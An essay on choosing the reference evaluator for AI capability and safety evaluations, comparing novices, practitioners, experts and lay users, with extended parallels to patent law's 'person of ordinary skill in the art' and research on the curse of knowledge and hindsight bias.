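# Who Should Serve as the Reference Evaluator for AI Capabilities and Safety

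## What a reference evaluator is and what it is used for

A reference evaluator is the kind of person whose performance or judgement serves as the standard for a verdict. In AI evaluation, the verdict is usually about what a system can do or how safe it is. A developer who calls a model "human-level" at chemistry has some human in mind. So does a hospital manager who finds a diagnostic tool good enough to use, or an official who worries that a chatbot could help a novice build a weapon. The candidates include the novice, who has little or no training in the field; the ordinary practitioner, who has the field's normal training and experience; the expert, who clearly knows more than ordinary practitioners; and the lay people who use a system or live with its results. The reference population is the group that the evaluators come from or stand for.

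The idea is older than AI. Patent examiners and courts ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a "person of ordinary skill in the art", an imagined ordinary practitioner. Examiners in medicine set pass marks by picturing a barely competent candidate.

Whether an AI system counts as above human level depends on which humans it is compared with. If novices average 20 on a hypothetical test, ordinary practitioners 50 and experts 80, a system that scores 60 is far above the novices, a little above the practitioners and well below the experts. A reader told only that the system is "above human level" cannot tell whether it was compared with novices or with ordinary practitioners.

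Whether an AI system outperforms a group of experts can depend on how the experts' scores are combined. Suppose one expert scores 100 and 60 on two tasks, and another scores 60 and 100. Each expert averages 80, but the best scores on each task average 100, so a system that averages 90 beats both experts and loses to their combined best. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses the more demanding baseline, with the best human attempt on each task as the expert score. At least two researchers attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading up on the field.

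Standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, also differ in which people they compare it with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require abilities that mature in adulthood and improve with schooling. It would then report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also uses percentiles, but of "skilled adults", with the 50th percentile counting as competent, the 90th as expert and the 99th as exceptional. Median performance can differ greatly between groups. On a test of tax law, a system could beat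 nearly every adult who finished school and still do worse than the median tax lawyer.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that AI researchers often recruit test-takers who are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. They propose replacing the single reference person with the whole world population. They define a question's difficulty as the negative logarithm of the share of that population that would answer it correctly. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

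### Baseliner, grader and imagined person

People do three different jobs in an evaluation, and the word "human" often covers all of them.

- The **baseliner** performs the same task as the AI system, so that someone can compare the two.
- The **grader** judges the quality or safety of an output. A grader can be a person or a program; an AI model that does this job is called a machine judge.
- The **imagined person** is someone whose viewpoint a grader adopts, and need not exist at all.

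For example, a model might be asked to write instructions for a laboratory procedure. A baseliner writes her own, and a grader marks both. If the question is whether a first-year student could follow the model's instructions, a grader with a doctorate has to put aside much of what he knows and read them as the student would. He may do this badly even if he is an excellent judge of the chemistry, because of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge: informed people tend to overestimate what less informed people know or can do.

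OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the work of 44 occupations, used people for both of the first two jobs. Professionals turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a finished product. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that product with the models' versions, without labels showing which was which. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human product in 47.6% of cases. That figure depends on both groups, since weaker baseliners would have raised it and more careless graders could have moved it either way.

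Some guidance on evaluation already separates these two jobs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the qualifications of their baseliners and, separately, those of their graders. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, also distinguish the baseline from the evaluator who judges outputs, and ask evaluation designers to consider whether that evaluator is a layperson or a domain expert. They distinguish both from the annotator, who labels the correct answers before the AI system sees the test. They also advise against letting the person who designed an evaluation grade it, since that person's expectations may influence the grades.

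Neither scheme has an entry for an imagined person, although evaluators rely on one fairly often. Romero and colleagues do so openly. They have no test results for the whole world, so they give a language model a question, the success rate of the group that answered it, and a description of both populations, and ask it to predict the success rate the whole world would have had.

### Expertise, accuracy, agreement and calibration

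Filling any of these jobs with experts does not guarantee a correct verdict. Expertise, accuracy, inter-rater agreement and calibration do not always occur together, though people often confuse them. Expertise is knowledge or skill in a field, which others usually infer from qualifications, experience and reputation. Accuracy is how close a person's judgements are to the truth. Inter-rater agreement is how far graders give the same verdict on the same item, and graders who share a blind spot can agree perfectly while all being wrong. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often their judgements prove right, so a well-calibrated person who is "75% sure" is right about three times in four.

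Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation tracks accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and other life sciences rated themselves and one another on how well they would answer factual questions in their own field, then answered five to ten such questions. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94. But the ratings barely predicted who gave the most accurate answers, and the correlation was not statistically significant in any workshop. The groups had only 13 to 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and after a round of discussion most of the correlations were in the expected direction. The study gives good reason to doubt reputation as a guide to accuracy within a group of professionals, but it does not show that professionals know no more than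 the public.

In that comparison, evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic favours the experts, who were more accurate and better calibrated than laypeople but still far too sure of themselves. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople made four predictions about the pandemic, each with a range they thought 75% likely to contain the true figure. For British deaths by the end of the year, the median expert guess was 30,000 and the median lay guess was 20,000, while the official count reached 75,346. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four true figures on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the laypeople's about 0.5.

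Agreement between graders is limited as evidence. In GDPval, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show which grader was right when they disagreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats high agreement as a sign that a test is reliable, but lists several possible causes of low agreement, including vague instructions, biased graders, and real uncertainty in the field.

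### How often "expert" goes undefined

If expertise, reputation and accuracy can diverge, a report that says only "experts judged the outputs" leaves out a good deal. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 computer science publications that described the development of a machine-learning system and had phrases such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. They found no explicit definition of the experts or non-experts involved in 51 of the papers, and for 29 of those they could not infer one from the study's design or participants.

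Where they could find or infer a basis, it was most often a profession (31 papers) or a degree or certificate (30), followed by time spent working in the field (20). The standard varied widely. The experts in one paper were engineers with more than ten years of machine maintenance experience, and those in another were board-certified dermatologists. A third paper described three graduate students and one undergraduate as experts in biology. Under the terms set out above, an undergraduate is hardly an ordinary practitioner, let alone an expert, yet a system could have been called "expert-level" just for matching this group.

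Díaz and Smith call their corpus a snapshot, and it is limited to English-language papers found by searching titles. The papers cover every stage of building a system, and in many of them experts labelled data or explained their field but never graded anything, so the review doesn't directly count bad baselines. Still, authors who put "expert" in a title had more reason than most to explain the word. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the same vague use of "expert" in safety testing. It says that a developer that reports an "expert" baseline should state the participants' fields and their education or professional experience.

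### The main positions

A clear definition of the reference evaluator still leaves open who it should be. There are four common answers, and each assumes a different purpose for evaluation.

Supporters of using ordinary practitioners argue that they are more representative. Ordinary practitioners do most of the work in any field, so an employer deciding whether a system can take over a task needs to know how it compares with the people who now do it. A system could lose to the best accountant in the country and still outdo nearly every accountant a client is likely to meet. GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) follows this reasoning in its choice of tasks, which come from real work products, but its professionals are less ordinary. It required at least four years in the occupation, got an average of 14, and selected for a record of recognition, promotion and management. GDPval therefore compares AI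 with rather successful professionals on everyday work, which is a harder standard than the typical worker would set.

The argument for using experts is that they catch errors that others miss. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of medicine, where specialists can spot subtle failures in a model's recommendations that automated scores miss. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes domain experts testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They went back to the papers and checked numbers, tables and mathematics, but only one in ten set out to check whether the system's citations were correct. Their expertise made them exacting about the substance of their own field but less so about citation errors, which a patient layperson might have found.

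There is also a case for using experts as the human baseline, especially where safety is at stake. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but could not tell whether to worry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human expert scores. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though in one of these comparisons the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

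Advocates of affected lay people argue that those who live with a system's mistakes have a claim to say which mistakes matter, and may know things that professionals do not. Díaz and Smith cite a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which social work graduate students and community members labelled Twitter posts that might foreshadow violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had helped to train the students for the task. Díaz and Smith concede that the effect on the finished model is unclear. The example shows that local experience can be a form of expertise, which is a reason to consult people who have it. It does not bear on the moral claim that people deserve a say because they bear the risk, which would stand even if their labels were no better than anyone else's.

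The remaining position is that each question needs its own kind of evaluator. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations of systems that people use, records separately whether evaluators are domain experts and whether they are intended users. For a tutoring program, a teacher is the expert and a student is the user, and they can answer different questions about it. For language systems, Díaz and Smith similarly suggest that linguists judge features of the language and community groups judge cultural nuance.

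The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses several reference persons. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, cybersecurity tasks range from novice level to work that typically requires more than ten years of human experience. On deliberately hard chemistry and biology questions, AISI compares models with people who have doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% and 38% respectively. AISI also tested whether AI helps people without a scientific background. Their odds of writing a workable virology protocol were 4.7 times as high with an AI model as with the internet alone. AISI needed both the specialists and the beginners to measure how models compare with experts and how much they help novices.

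The weakness of this approach is that whoever reports the result can choose which comparison to use. In the invented example, a developer whose system scores 60 could advertise it as better than the ordinary practitioner and describe it in a safety report as far below an expert.

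## How patent law defines an ordinary practitioner and uses experts to speak for one

Parties to a patent dispute also want the comparison that suits them, and American courts have dealt with this problem since 1851. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The invention must be new and useful, and it must not have been obvious to an imagined person of ordinary skill in the art. The graders are patent examiners, judges and juries, often helped by expert witnesses who know far more than that person. There is no baseliner, because nobody gives an ordinary engineer the same problem to see whether she solves it.

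### From the ordinary mechanic to ordinary creativity

At first, American courts required only that an invention be new and useful, as Justice Joseph Story held in an 1825 case about a machine for making shingles. *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts* (Traficonte and Armstrong, 2024) traces the use of an ordinary practitioner as a standard to the Supreme Court's decision in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851). Hotchkiss and his colleagues had patented a clay or porcelain doorknob when doorknobs were usually metal or wood. The Court held the patent invalid because the new knob had taken no more skill than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business".

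Congress put the idea of an ordinary practitioner into the Patent Act of 1952. Under section 103 of the current Act (35 U.S.C. 103), an inventor cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". "Art" means a technical field. Whoever judges obviousness compares the invention with the "prior art", which is roughly everything already known in that field.

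The section specifies both a person and a date, and a grader can get either wrong. Eisenberg (2004) points out in *Obvious to Whom?* that the two mistakes have opposite effects. Someone who judges an invention years later, after reading the inventor's own explanation, tends to overestimate how obvious it was, and experiments on patent decisions have confirmed this hindsight bias. Someone who lacks the field's skills may be impressed by a step that any working engineer would have taken. Eisenberg complains that the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, worked hard to prevent hindsight bias but did little about graders' lack of skill.

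Courts still use the Supreme Court's analysis in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) to decide whether an invention was obvious. They establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. They may also consider real-world evidence, such as commercial success or failed attempts by others. Failed attempts are the nearest thing patent law has to a human baseline, since they show real people working on the same problem. But the Court did not explain how to determine the level of skill. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) observes that in *Graham* itself, the Court declared that a person of ordinary skill would have seen the answer immediately, without describing that person's expertise.

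For a long time, the Federal Circuit viewed the ordinary practitioner as someone who follows the field's conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate. Judge Giles Rich, who had helped draft the 1952 Patent Act, gave this description in a 1985 opinion. Eisenberg calls it circular at best. If anyone who obtains a patent is by definition more than ordinary, each new patent holder leaves the group that defines the standard, which lowers the standard and makes the next patent easier to get.

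The Supreme Court considered the ordinary practitioner again in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor. Adjustable pedals and pedals with sensors already existed. The Federal Circuit had sided with the patent holder because it found no specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the two. The Supreme Court found this test too rigid. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who responds to market pressure and can often combine ideas from several patents. In this case, that person had an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, and knew about pedal control systems.

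However, the law presumes that the person of ordinary skill knows all the prior art in the field, including obscure publications and even patent applications that were still secret at the time, which is more than any real expert knows. In 1966 Judge Rich pictured the inventor working in his shop with the prior art hanging on the walls around him. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen suggest that this fiction may encourage inventors to search widely, and that it spares courts from arguing about which documents an ordinary engineer would have come across. But it also means that nobody could find the person of ordinary skill by surveying engineers.

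### How a court settles the level of skill

In a lawsuit, each party first proposes a description of the ordinary practitioner, usually a degree plus some years of experience in a named field. The accused infringer wants to show that the invention was obvious, so it proposes a highly trained specialist, while the patent holder proposes someone as close to a layperson as the court is likely to accept.

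The judge or jury then decides. In *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983), the Federal Circuit listed six factors to consider:

- the inventor's education
- the kinds of problems that arise in the field
- earlier solutions to those problems
- how quickly the field produces innovations
- how sophisticated the technology is
- the education of people who work in the field

The court warned against substituting the viewpoint of a judge, a layperson or "geniuses in the art at hand" for the ordinary practitioner's. The inventor's education is the most awkward item on the list, because a court that models the ordinary practitioner on the inventor may imagine someone who already has the insight behind the invention. Durie and Lemley (2008), in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions*, warn that a great many inventions will then look obvious.

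The choice of ordinary practitioner can affect the outcome of a case, as it did in *Daiichi v. Apotex* (2007). Daiichi held a patent on treating ear infections with the antibiotic ofloxacin. Apotex, the accused infringer, proposed a physician with a detailed understanding of ear diseases who was also a pharmaceutical scientist with a doctorate. Daiichi proposed a general practitioner or paediatrician of modest experience. The trial court agreed with Daiichi because such doctors are often the first to treat ear infections. The Federal Circuit reversed and held the patent invalid. It defined the ordinary practitioner as someone who develops ear treatments, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation, largely because the inventors were researchers with advanced degrees.

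Each side had described a plausible ordinary practitioner, since a general practitioner is ordinary among doctors who prescribe ear drops and a specialist is ordinary among people who develop them. The courts disagreed about which of these populations to use as the reference, and the words "the art" in section 103 do not specify one.

Such careful argument is unusual. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen had coders read 690 court opinions that mentioned the skilled person. In a subset of 500, they found 318 with at least one ruling about who that person was or what they would know or do. Most of these rulings gave little or no reasoning, and thorough reasoning appeared in no more than 3% of either trial or appeal opinions. The most common of the six factors appeared in only about 4%. *KSR* made little difference. In the five years after it, courts mentioned the skilled person only about 16% more often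 per thousand words than in the five years before.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen conclude that the skilled person has surprisingly little influence on patent decisions. They may be right, but a court's short discussion of the skilled person is weak evidence of what influenced the judge. Sometimes the parties agree on a description and leave the court nothing to decide. Durie and Lemley report that parties rarely spend much time arguing about the description, and Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found arguments about the substance of the lower court's treatment in the briefs of only 11 of the 101 appeals they examined.

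### What qualifies an expert to speak for the ordinary practitioner

The description also determines who may testify. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Kyocera Senco Industrial Tools Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2022), about powered nail guns. Koki, the accused infringer, had proposed that the skilled person would have a master's degree in mechanical engineering and at least two years' experience designing power nailers, a bachelor's degree and five years' experience, or ten years' experience alone. Kyocera did not contest this. Its expert, Dr. John Pratt, had advanced engineering degrees and extensive experience designing tools that drive fasteners, but he had never designed a power nailer. The court held that he could not testify on any issue that depended on the skilled person's viewpoint, because a witness without at least ordinary skill cannot offer relevant or reliable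 opinions on such issues.

An expert witness must have at least ordinary skill in the field, but may have more. The Federal Circuit repeated an earlier warning that a rule requiring exactly ordinary skill would shut out exceptional engineers for being "not ordinary enough". A world authority on nail guns may therefore speak for the ordinary nail-gun designer, but an eminent engineer from a neighbouring field may not. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New bar for expert testimony warrants legal analysis when selecting experts* says that litigants now use the rule to try to exclude each other's experts. Both sides therefore have a reason to take the definition of ordinary skill seriously early on, which Kyocera had not done.

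Planmeca, a maker of dental scanners, later asked for a stricter rule, under which an expert must have had ordinary skill at the time of the invention. In the Federal Circuit's *Osseo Imaging, LLC v. Planmeca USA Inc* (2024), the skilled person had a bachelor's degree in electrical or computer engineering and three to five years' experience in diagnostic imaging, and the alleged date of invention was 1999. Planmeca argued that Osseo's expert, Dr. Omid Kia, had not gained the necessary experience until eight to ten years later, and so could not speak for a practitioner of 1999. The court held that this would not disqualify him even if it were true, because an expert can acquire the skill later and then learn what ordinary practitioners knew at the time. The other side may cross-examine the expert about the gap to attack their credibility, and the expert can respond by explaining how they learned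 the earlier viewpoint.

An expert witness who knows more than the ordinary practitioner must start from the agreed or proposed description of that person. She then works out what the prior art contained on the relevant date, leaving out anything later, and explains what someone with that training would have made of it, such as whether they would have had reason to combine two earlier designs. In *Broadcom v. Emulex* (2013), the ordinary practitioner was an electrical engineer with at least a bachelor's degree and several years of relevant experience. Expert testimony indicated that adding a data path to an earlier circuit would have stopped it from working for its intended purpose. Other engineers can check that claim, so it is better evidence than a bare assertion that the ordinary engineer would not have thought of it.

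None of these rules tests whether the witness has set aside what she knows. The skill requirement excludes people who know too little, but it doesn't address the curse of knowledge, which affects witnesses who know more than the person they speak for. Courts leave that problem to cross-examination and the opposing expert. Eisenberg doubts that this contest produces dispassionate advice, because the stakes are high by then and the experts have reason to favor the side that hired them.

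### Why a higher level of skill cuts both ways

Patent holders do not always want the court to assume a low level of skill. In exchange for a patent, an inventor has to teach the public how to make and use the invention. Section 112 of the Act requires a description that would "enable any person skilled in the art" to do so, which lawyers call enablement. The more this person can work out unaided, the less the inventor has to explain.

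Suppose the ofloxacin patent told the reader to treat ear infections with ofloxacin drops but left out the strength of the drops, the liquid to dissolve the drug in and the dose. Suppose also that earlier papers had reported good results from drops containing a closely related antibiotic.

| Assumed person | Would the drops have been obvious? | Could this person make and use them from the patent? |
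|---|---|---|
| General practitioner | No. She would not think of switching from one antibiotic to the other. | No. She has never formulated a drug. |
| Ear specialist with formulation training | Yes. Success with the related drug suggests it. | Yes. Routine tests would settle the strength and the dose. |

The thin patent fails whether the court chooses the general practitioner or the specialist. It would survive only if its owner could use the general practitioner to judge obviousness and the specialist to judge the instructions. Adding the missing details would save the patent if the court chose the general practitioner, but not if it chose the specialist, because the drops would still be obvious to the specialist.

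Using the same person for both obviousness and enablement thus limits how far a party can tailor the standard to its needs. Courts in Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's sample did not explicitly distinguish between the two persons when they dealt with both questions in one opinion. A patent holder who argues for a low level of skill to escape obviousness will have to meet a higher standard of explanation. A more capable person can hurt patent holders on obviousness but help them on enablement. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite Sean Seymore, who suggested that if *KSR*'s more creative person also applies to enablement, examiners may find it harder to reject a patent for insufficient instructions.

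Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would rather use two ordinary practitioners than one. They would judge obviousness from a researcher's viewpoint, because the issue is whether an advance is large enough to deserve a patent. Enablement is about whether the public has learned enough, so the natural viewpoint is that of someone who will use the invention. This split could make both requirements harder for patent holders to meet, since researchers find more things obvious and users need fuller instructions. It gives up the safeguard of a single standard, but it need not bring back the freedom to choose between standards if the law defines both practitioners in advance. AI developers could likewise name their reference evaluators before testing.

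### How real should the person be?

Several scholars want the imaginary practitioner to resemble real ones more closely. Eisenberg proposes that the patent office consult people who currently work in the field before it grants a patent. She argues that practitioners rely on tacit knowledge, the judgement and craft skill that people gain on the job and rarely write down, so a grader who compares an invention only with documents will underestimate what an ordinary engineer could do. Patent examiners have technical training, but they are at best former practitioners whose practical skills decline with time, and they differ in how readily they grant patents. Eisenberg adds that less distinguished practitioners might suit the task better than the leaders whom scientific journals and funders like to recruit, because the question is what would be obvious to someone ordinary.

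She acknowledges that outside review of every application would cost far too much, because most patents cover technology that nobody ever uses, licenses or litigates. Applications also usually stay confidential for at least 18 months. Worst of all, the people with the right current knowledge often work for the applicant's competitors. She suggests paying reviewers, disclosing their names and asking groups of them to advise on whole categories of applications.

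Durie and Lemley doubt that this would improve the final decisions. "Obvious" means something different in patent law than it does to an engineer, and they would let technical experts decide obviousness only in a structured adversarial setting such as litigation, if at all. This is a good objection to letting practitioners decide whether an invention is obvious, but a weaker one to asking them what people in their field routinely know and do, and leaving the examiner to apply the law.

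Durie and Lemley propose limiting what the ordinary practitioner is presumed to know. They welcome *KSR*'s recognition that this person has ordinary creativity, but think it unfair to assume perfect information as well. Suppose an engineer improves a well-known device in a way that would be obvious to anyone who had read a patent application that is still secret. None of her colleagues could have read it, yet the law may treat her improvement as obvious. Durie and Lemley would count only the prior art that a practitioner would reasonably have been aware of, or at the very least exclude secret material. They also object to the way courts discount real reactions. In a 2007 case, the Federal Circuit gave little weight to an expert's testimony that the inventor's work had surprised him, because he had not known all the prior art. His surprise was still rather good evidence if the aim is to learn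 what practitioners found obvious.

The realistic approach has drawbacks. Two people could get patents on obvious variants of the same thing, as Durie and Lemley acknowledge, though only if the later inventor could not have known of the earlier work. Courts would also have to decide what an ordinary practitioner could reasonably have found, a question that the presumption of complete knowledge avoids. A rule that excluded only secret material would be much easier to apply.

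Traficonte and Armstrong think patent law should replace the single skilled person with a "team having ordinary skills in the arts". Groups now produce most inventions, and many of these groups draw on several disciplines. A team may find obvious what none of its members would have thought of alone, so a single-person standard allows patents on things that teams do routinely. A few courts have moved in this direction, mostly in cases about drugs. In *Indivior v. Dr. Reddy's* (2019), which concerned a dissolving film for opioid addiction, the Federal Circuit accepted a skilled person with a bachelor's degree who worked in a team with someone experienced in making films. It dismissed as "nitpicking" a request to give the team more collective experience. The European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners also allow the skilled person to be a group.

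One objection to a group standard is that section 103 refers to "a person", and Traficonte and Armstrong accept that a literal reading favours an individual. But Durie and Lemley think the Federal Circuit would probably have accepted a group even before *KSR*. A more serious difficulty is deciding how skilled the team should be. Lucas Osborn, who also favours a group model, argues that courts should be slower to find inventions obvious in highly skilled, team-based fields, because few people with those skills work on any given problem. Traficonte and Armstrong treat the team itself as the inventor, so they argue instead that the standard for a patent should rise substantially in fields dominated by very skilled teams.

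### AI tools and the level of ordinary skill

If an ordinary practitioner's colleagues can affect what counts as obvious, perhaps her software can too. In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on how AI affects the level of ordinary skill. The argument for raising that level follows naturally from existing doctrine. The speed of innovation and the sophistication of the technology are already on the Federal Circuit's list of factors, and under *KSR* the skilled person pursues the known options within his or her technical grasp. A chemist with a model that proposes and ranks compounds has more options within her grasp. Durie and Lemley similarly reasoned that once everyone was moving their business online, doing the same with one more business was obvious, even if no document suggested it. Ryan Abbott goes further in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), arguing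 that once inventive machines become the standard means of research in a field, courts should ask what would be obvious to such a machine.

In law, the skilled person already knows all the prior art, so a tool that merely finds documents adds nothing. AI raises the level of ordinary skill only if it helps people combine or test ideas. A tool that only a few leading laboratories have is not part of ordinary skill, and a tool that appeared after the filing date is irrelevant. Under Section 103, how someone made an invention does not count against its patentability, so an inventor's own use of AI does not make the result obvious. A higher level of skill would make more inventions obvious, but it would also let patents give less detailed instructions.

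These replies limit the argument but do not defeat it. Whether AI has raised ordinary skill in a field depends on how many ordinary practitioners used the tools on the relevant date and what they could do with them. An uplift study, in which practitioners work on the same problems with and without AI, would be direct evidence, but it would have to use a model from the right period because a later one may have been trained on the solutions.

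European patent law also judges obviousness from the viewpoint of "a person skilled in the art", and parties have begun to offer chatbot answers as evidence of what that person would understand. The European Patent Office's boards of appeal declined to accept such answers as the skilled person's understanding in two cases, T 1193/23 and T 206/22. In T 1193/23 the board reasoned that an answer rests on training data unknown to the user and may be sensitive to the wording of the question. The popularity of chatbots is therefore no reason to assume that an answer reflects how skilled people understood the field at the relevant date.

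Dr. Kia, who testified in the American scanner case, may also have acquired his skill too late. But he could explain what people in the field had known in 1999, and Planmeca's lawyers could question him about it. A chatbot may have been trained on the patent and later publications, and it cannot reliably separate out what it learned from earlier sources. The party submitting its answer may also have tried many wordings of the question and kept the most helpful result. A chatbot could still help find a textbook from the right period, and a party could then offer the textbook itself as evidence.

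## How knowing more shifts a judgement made on someone else's behalf

People also have trouble setting aside what they know. A common explanation is that a specialist estimating how a beginner would do starts from her own knowledge and adjusts too little for how much less the beginner knows.

### The curse of knowledge as a weighted average

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, describe this error with a simple model. If the "target" is the person whose viewpoint the evaluator has to adopt, then

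judgement = (1 − w) × target's true value + w × evaluator's own value

The weight w measures the curse of knowledge. An evaluator with a w of 0 reproduces the target's view, and one with a w of 1 assumes everybody knows what she knows. Under probability theory, w should be 0. If Ann knows everything Bob knows and more, her best prediction of Bob's forecast is the one his own information supports, so her extra information should make no difference.

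Suppose a beginner needs 40 minutes to set up a piece of laboratory equipment and an expert needs 10. The expert has to estimate how long the beginner will take.

| w | Expert's estimate of the beginner's time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes |
| 0.25 | 32.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 25 minutes |
| 0.75 | 17.5 minutes |
| 1 | 10 minutes |

If w is 0.5, the expert allows the beginner two and a half times as long as she would need herself. She may well think this is generous, but the beginner will need 15 minutes more than that.

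The error is w times the gap between the evaluator and the target. With the same w of 0.5, a moderately skilled person who needs 20 minutes would estimate 30. That estimate is closer to the truth than the expert's, even though this person is no better at setting knowledge aside. The model describes the error but does not establish its cause, since several mental processes could produce the same w.

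### Predicting what less informed people will think or do

Camerer and colleagues measured w by having business students predict other students' predictions. First, 51 students read reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and forecast each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and estimated the first group's average forecast. They earned money for each estimate within 10% of that average, so they had a reason to ignore the actual earnings. Their estimates still tended to fall between the first group's forecast and the actual figure.

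Students who had not seen the 1980 earnings could guess the first group's average without consistent bias. The task was therefore possible, and the informed students probably got it wrong because of their extra knowledge.

One of the reports suggests how knowing the answer can mislead. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, had made an acquisition that cut its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the report's writers expected a smaller effect in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The remark about the acquisition stands out mainly because it explains the rise, so a student who knows about the rise might assume that any careful reader would have added back the 30 cents. A reader who doesn't know about it has less reason to notice the remark.

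Camerer and colleagues tested whether competition corrects such mistakes, as economists might expect. They had two groups of nine informed students trade an asset that paid out the average forecast of the earlier, uninformed group, so anyone who overpaid lost money. After trading, these students showed about half as much bias as informed students who had worked alone, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders made slightly more than their share of bids and offers, which may have helped reduce the others' bias.

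The informed students in that experiment had one extra fact, while Pamela Hinds (1999) studied people with years of extra practice. She asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task, then compared the predictions with the novices' actual times. The experts predicted badly, underestimating how long novices would need. Intermediate users came closer, as the weighted average would suggest.

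People can make this mistake without years of practice. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. The participants' own knowledge affected their estimates. The experiments covered both whether estimates are right on average and whether they separate the questions novices find easy from those they find hard. An expert who expects too much of novices on every question may still rank the questions correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two tasks is harder.

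### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is closely related to the curse of knowledge, and Camerer and colleagues treat it as the same error occurring over time. The extra knowledge is how things turned out, and the less informed person is someone at an earlier date, possibly the evaluator herself. But either bias can occur without the other. A surgeon can overestimate what students will follow in tomorrow's lecture, when there is no outcome to look back on. A juror who hears that a bridge collapsed can overestimate how foreseeable the collapse was without knowing any engineering. Expert witnesses in patent cases have to guard against both biases, because they have expertise and have already seen the invention.

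*When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a city should pay people to tend a bridge through the winter, when a flood might wreck it. Of the participants who considered the question in advance, 24% thought the city should hire the bridge tenders. Participants who knew the flood had happened were far more likely to say the city should have hired them, and they judged the flood to have been more probable.

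Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, applied this kind of experiment to patent law. He gave law students about a page on a technical problem and the prior art, taken from real patent cases. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without a personal coach, which the inventor had solved by marking finger positions on the ball. The other was how to make a fishing lure taste salty, which the inventor had solved by putting salt in the plastic. The students judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill, some without being told the inventor's solution and others after reading a description of it. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, report that 24% of the students who had not seen the baseball solution thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%.

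According to Peter Zura's blog post *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), Mandel also concluded that judges are as prone to hindsight bias as jurors, and that patent examiners do only slightly better. Mandel's participants were students, so his experiment alone cannot establish either point. Tan (2022) looked for hindsight bias in real patent examination, using data on accepted and rejected applications and the objections applicants wrote. Tan argues that once a technical path has succeeded, examiners struggle to see why a sensible person might have taken another. Inventors who move into unfamiliar technology should then suffer most, because they had the most reasons to choose another path.

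Knowing the outcome can sway evaluators even when they share a profession with the person they judge. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had suffered either temporary or permanent harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that was identical except for an injury of the opposite severity, and each reviewer saw only one version. Reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

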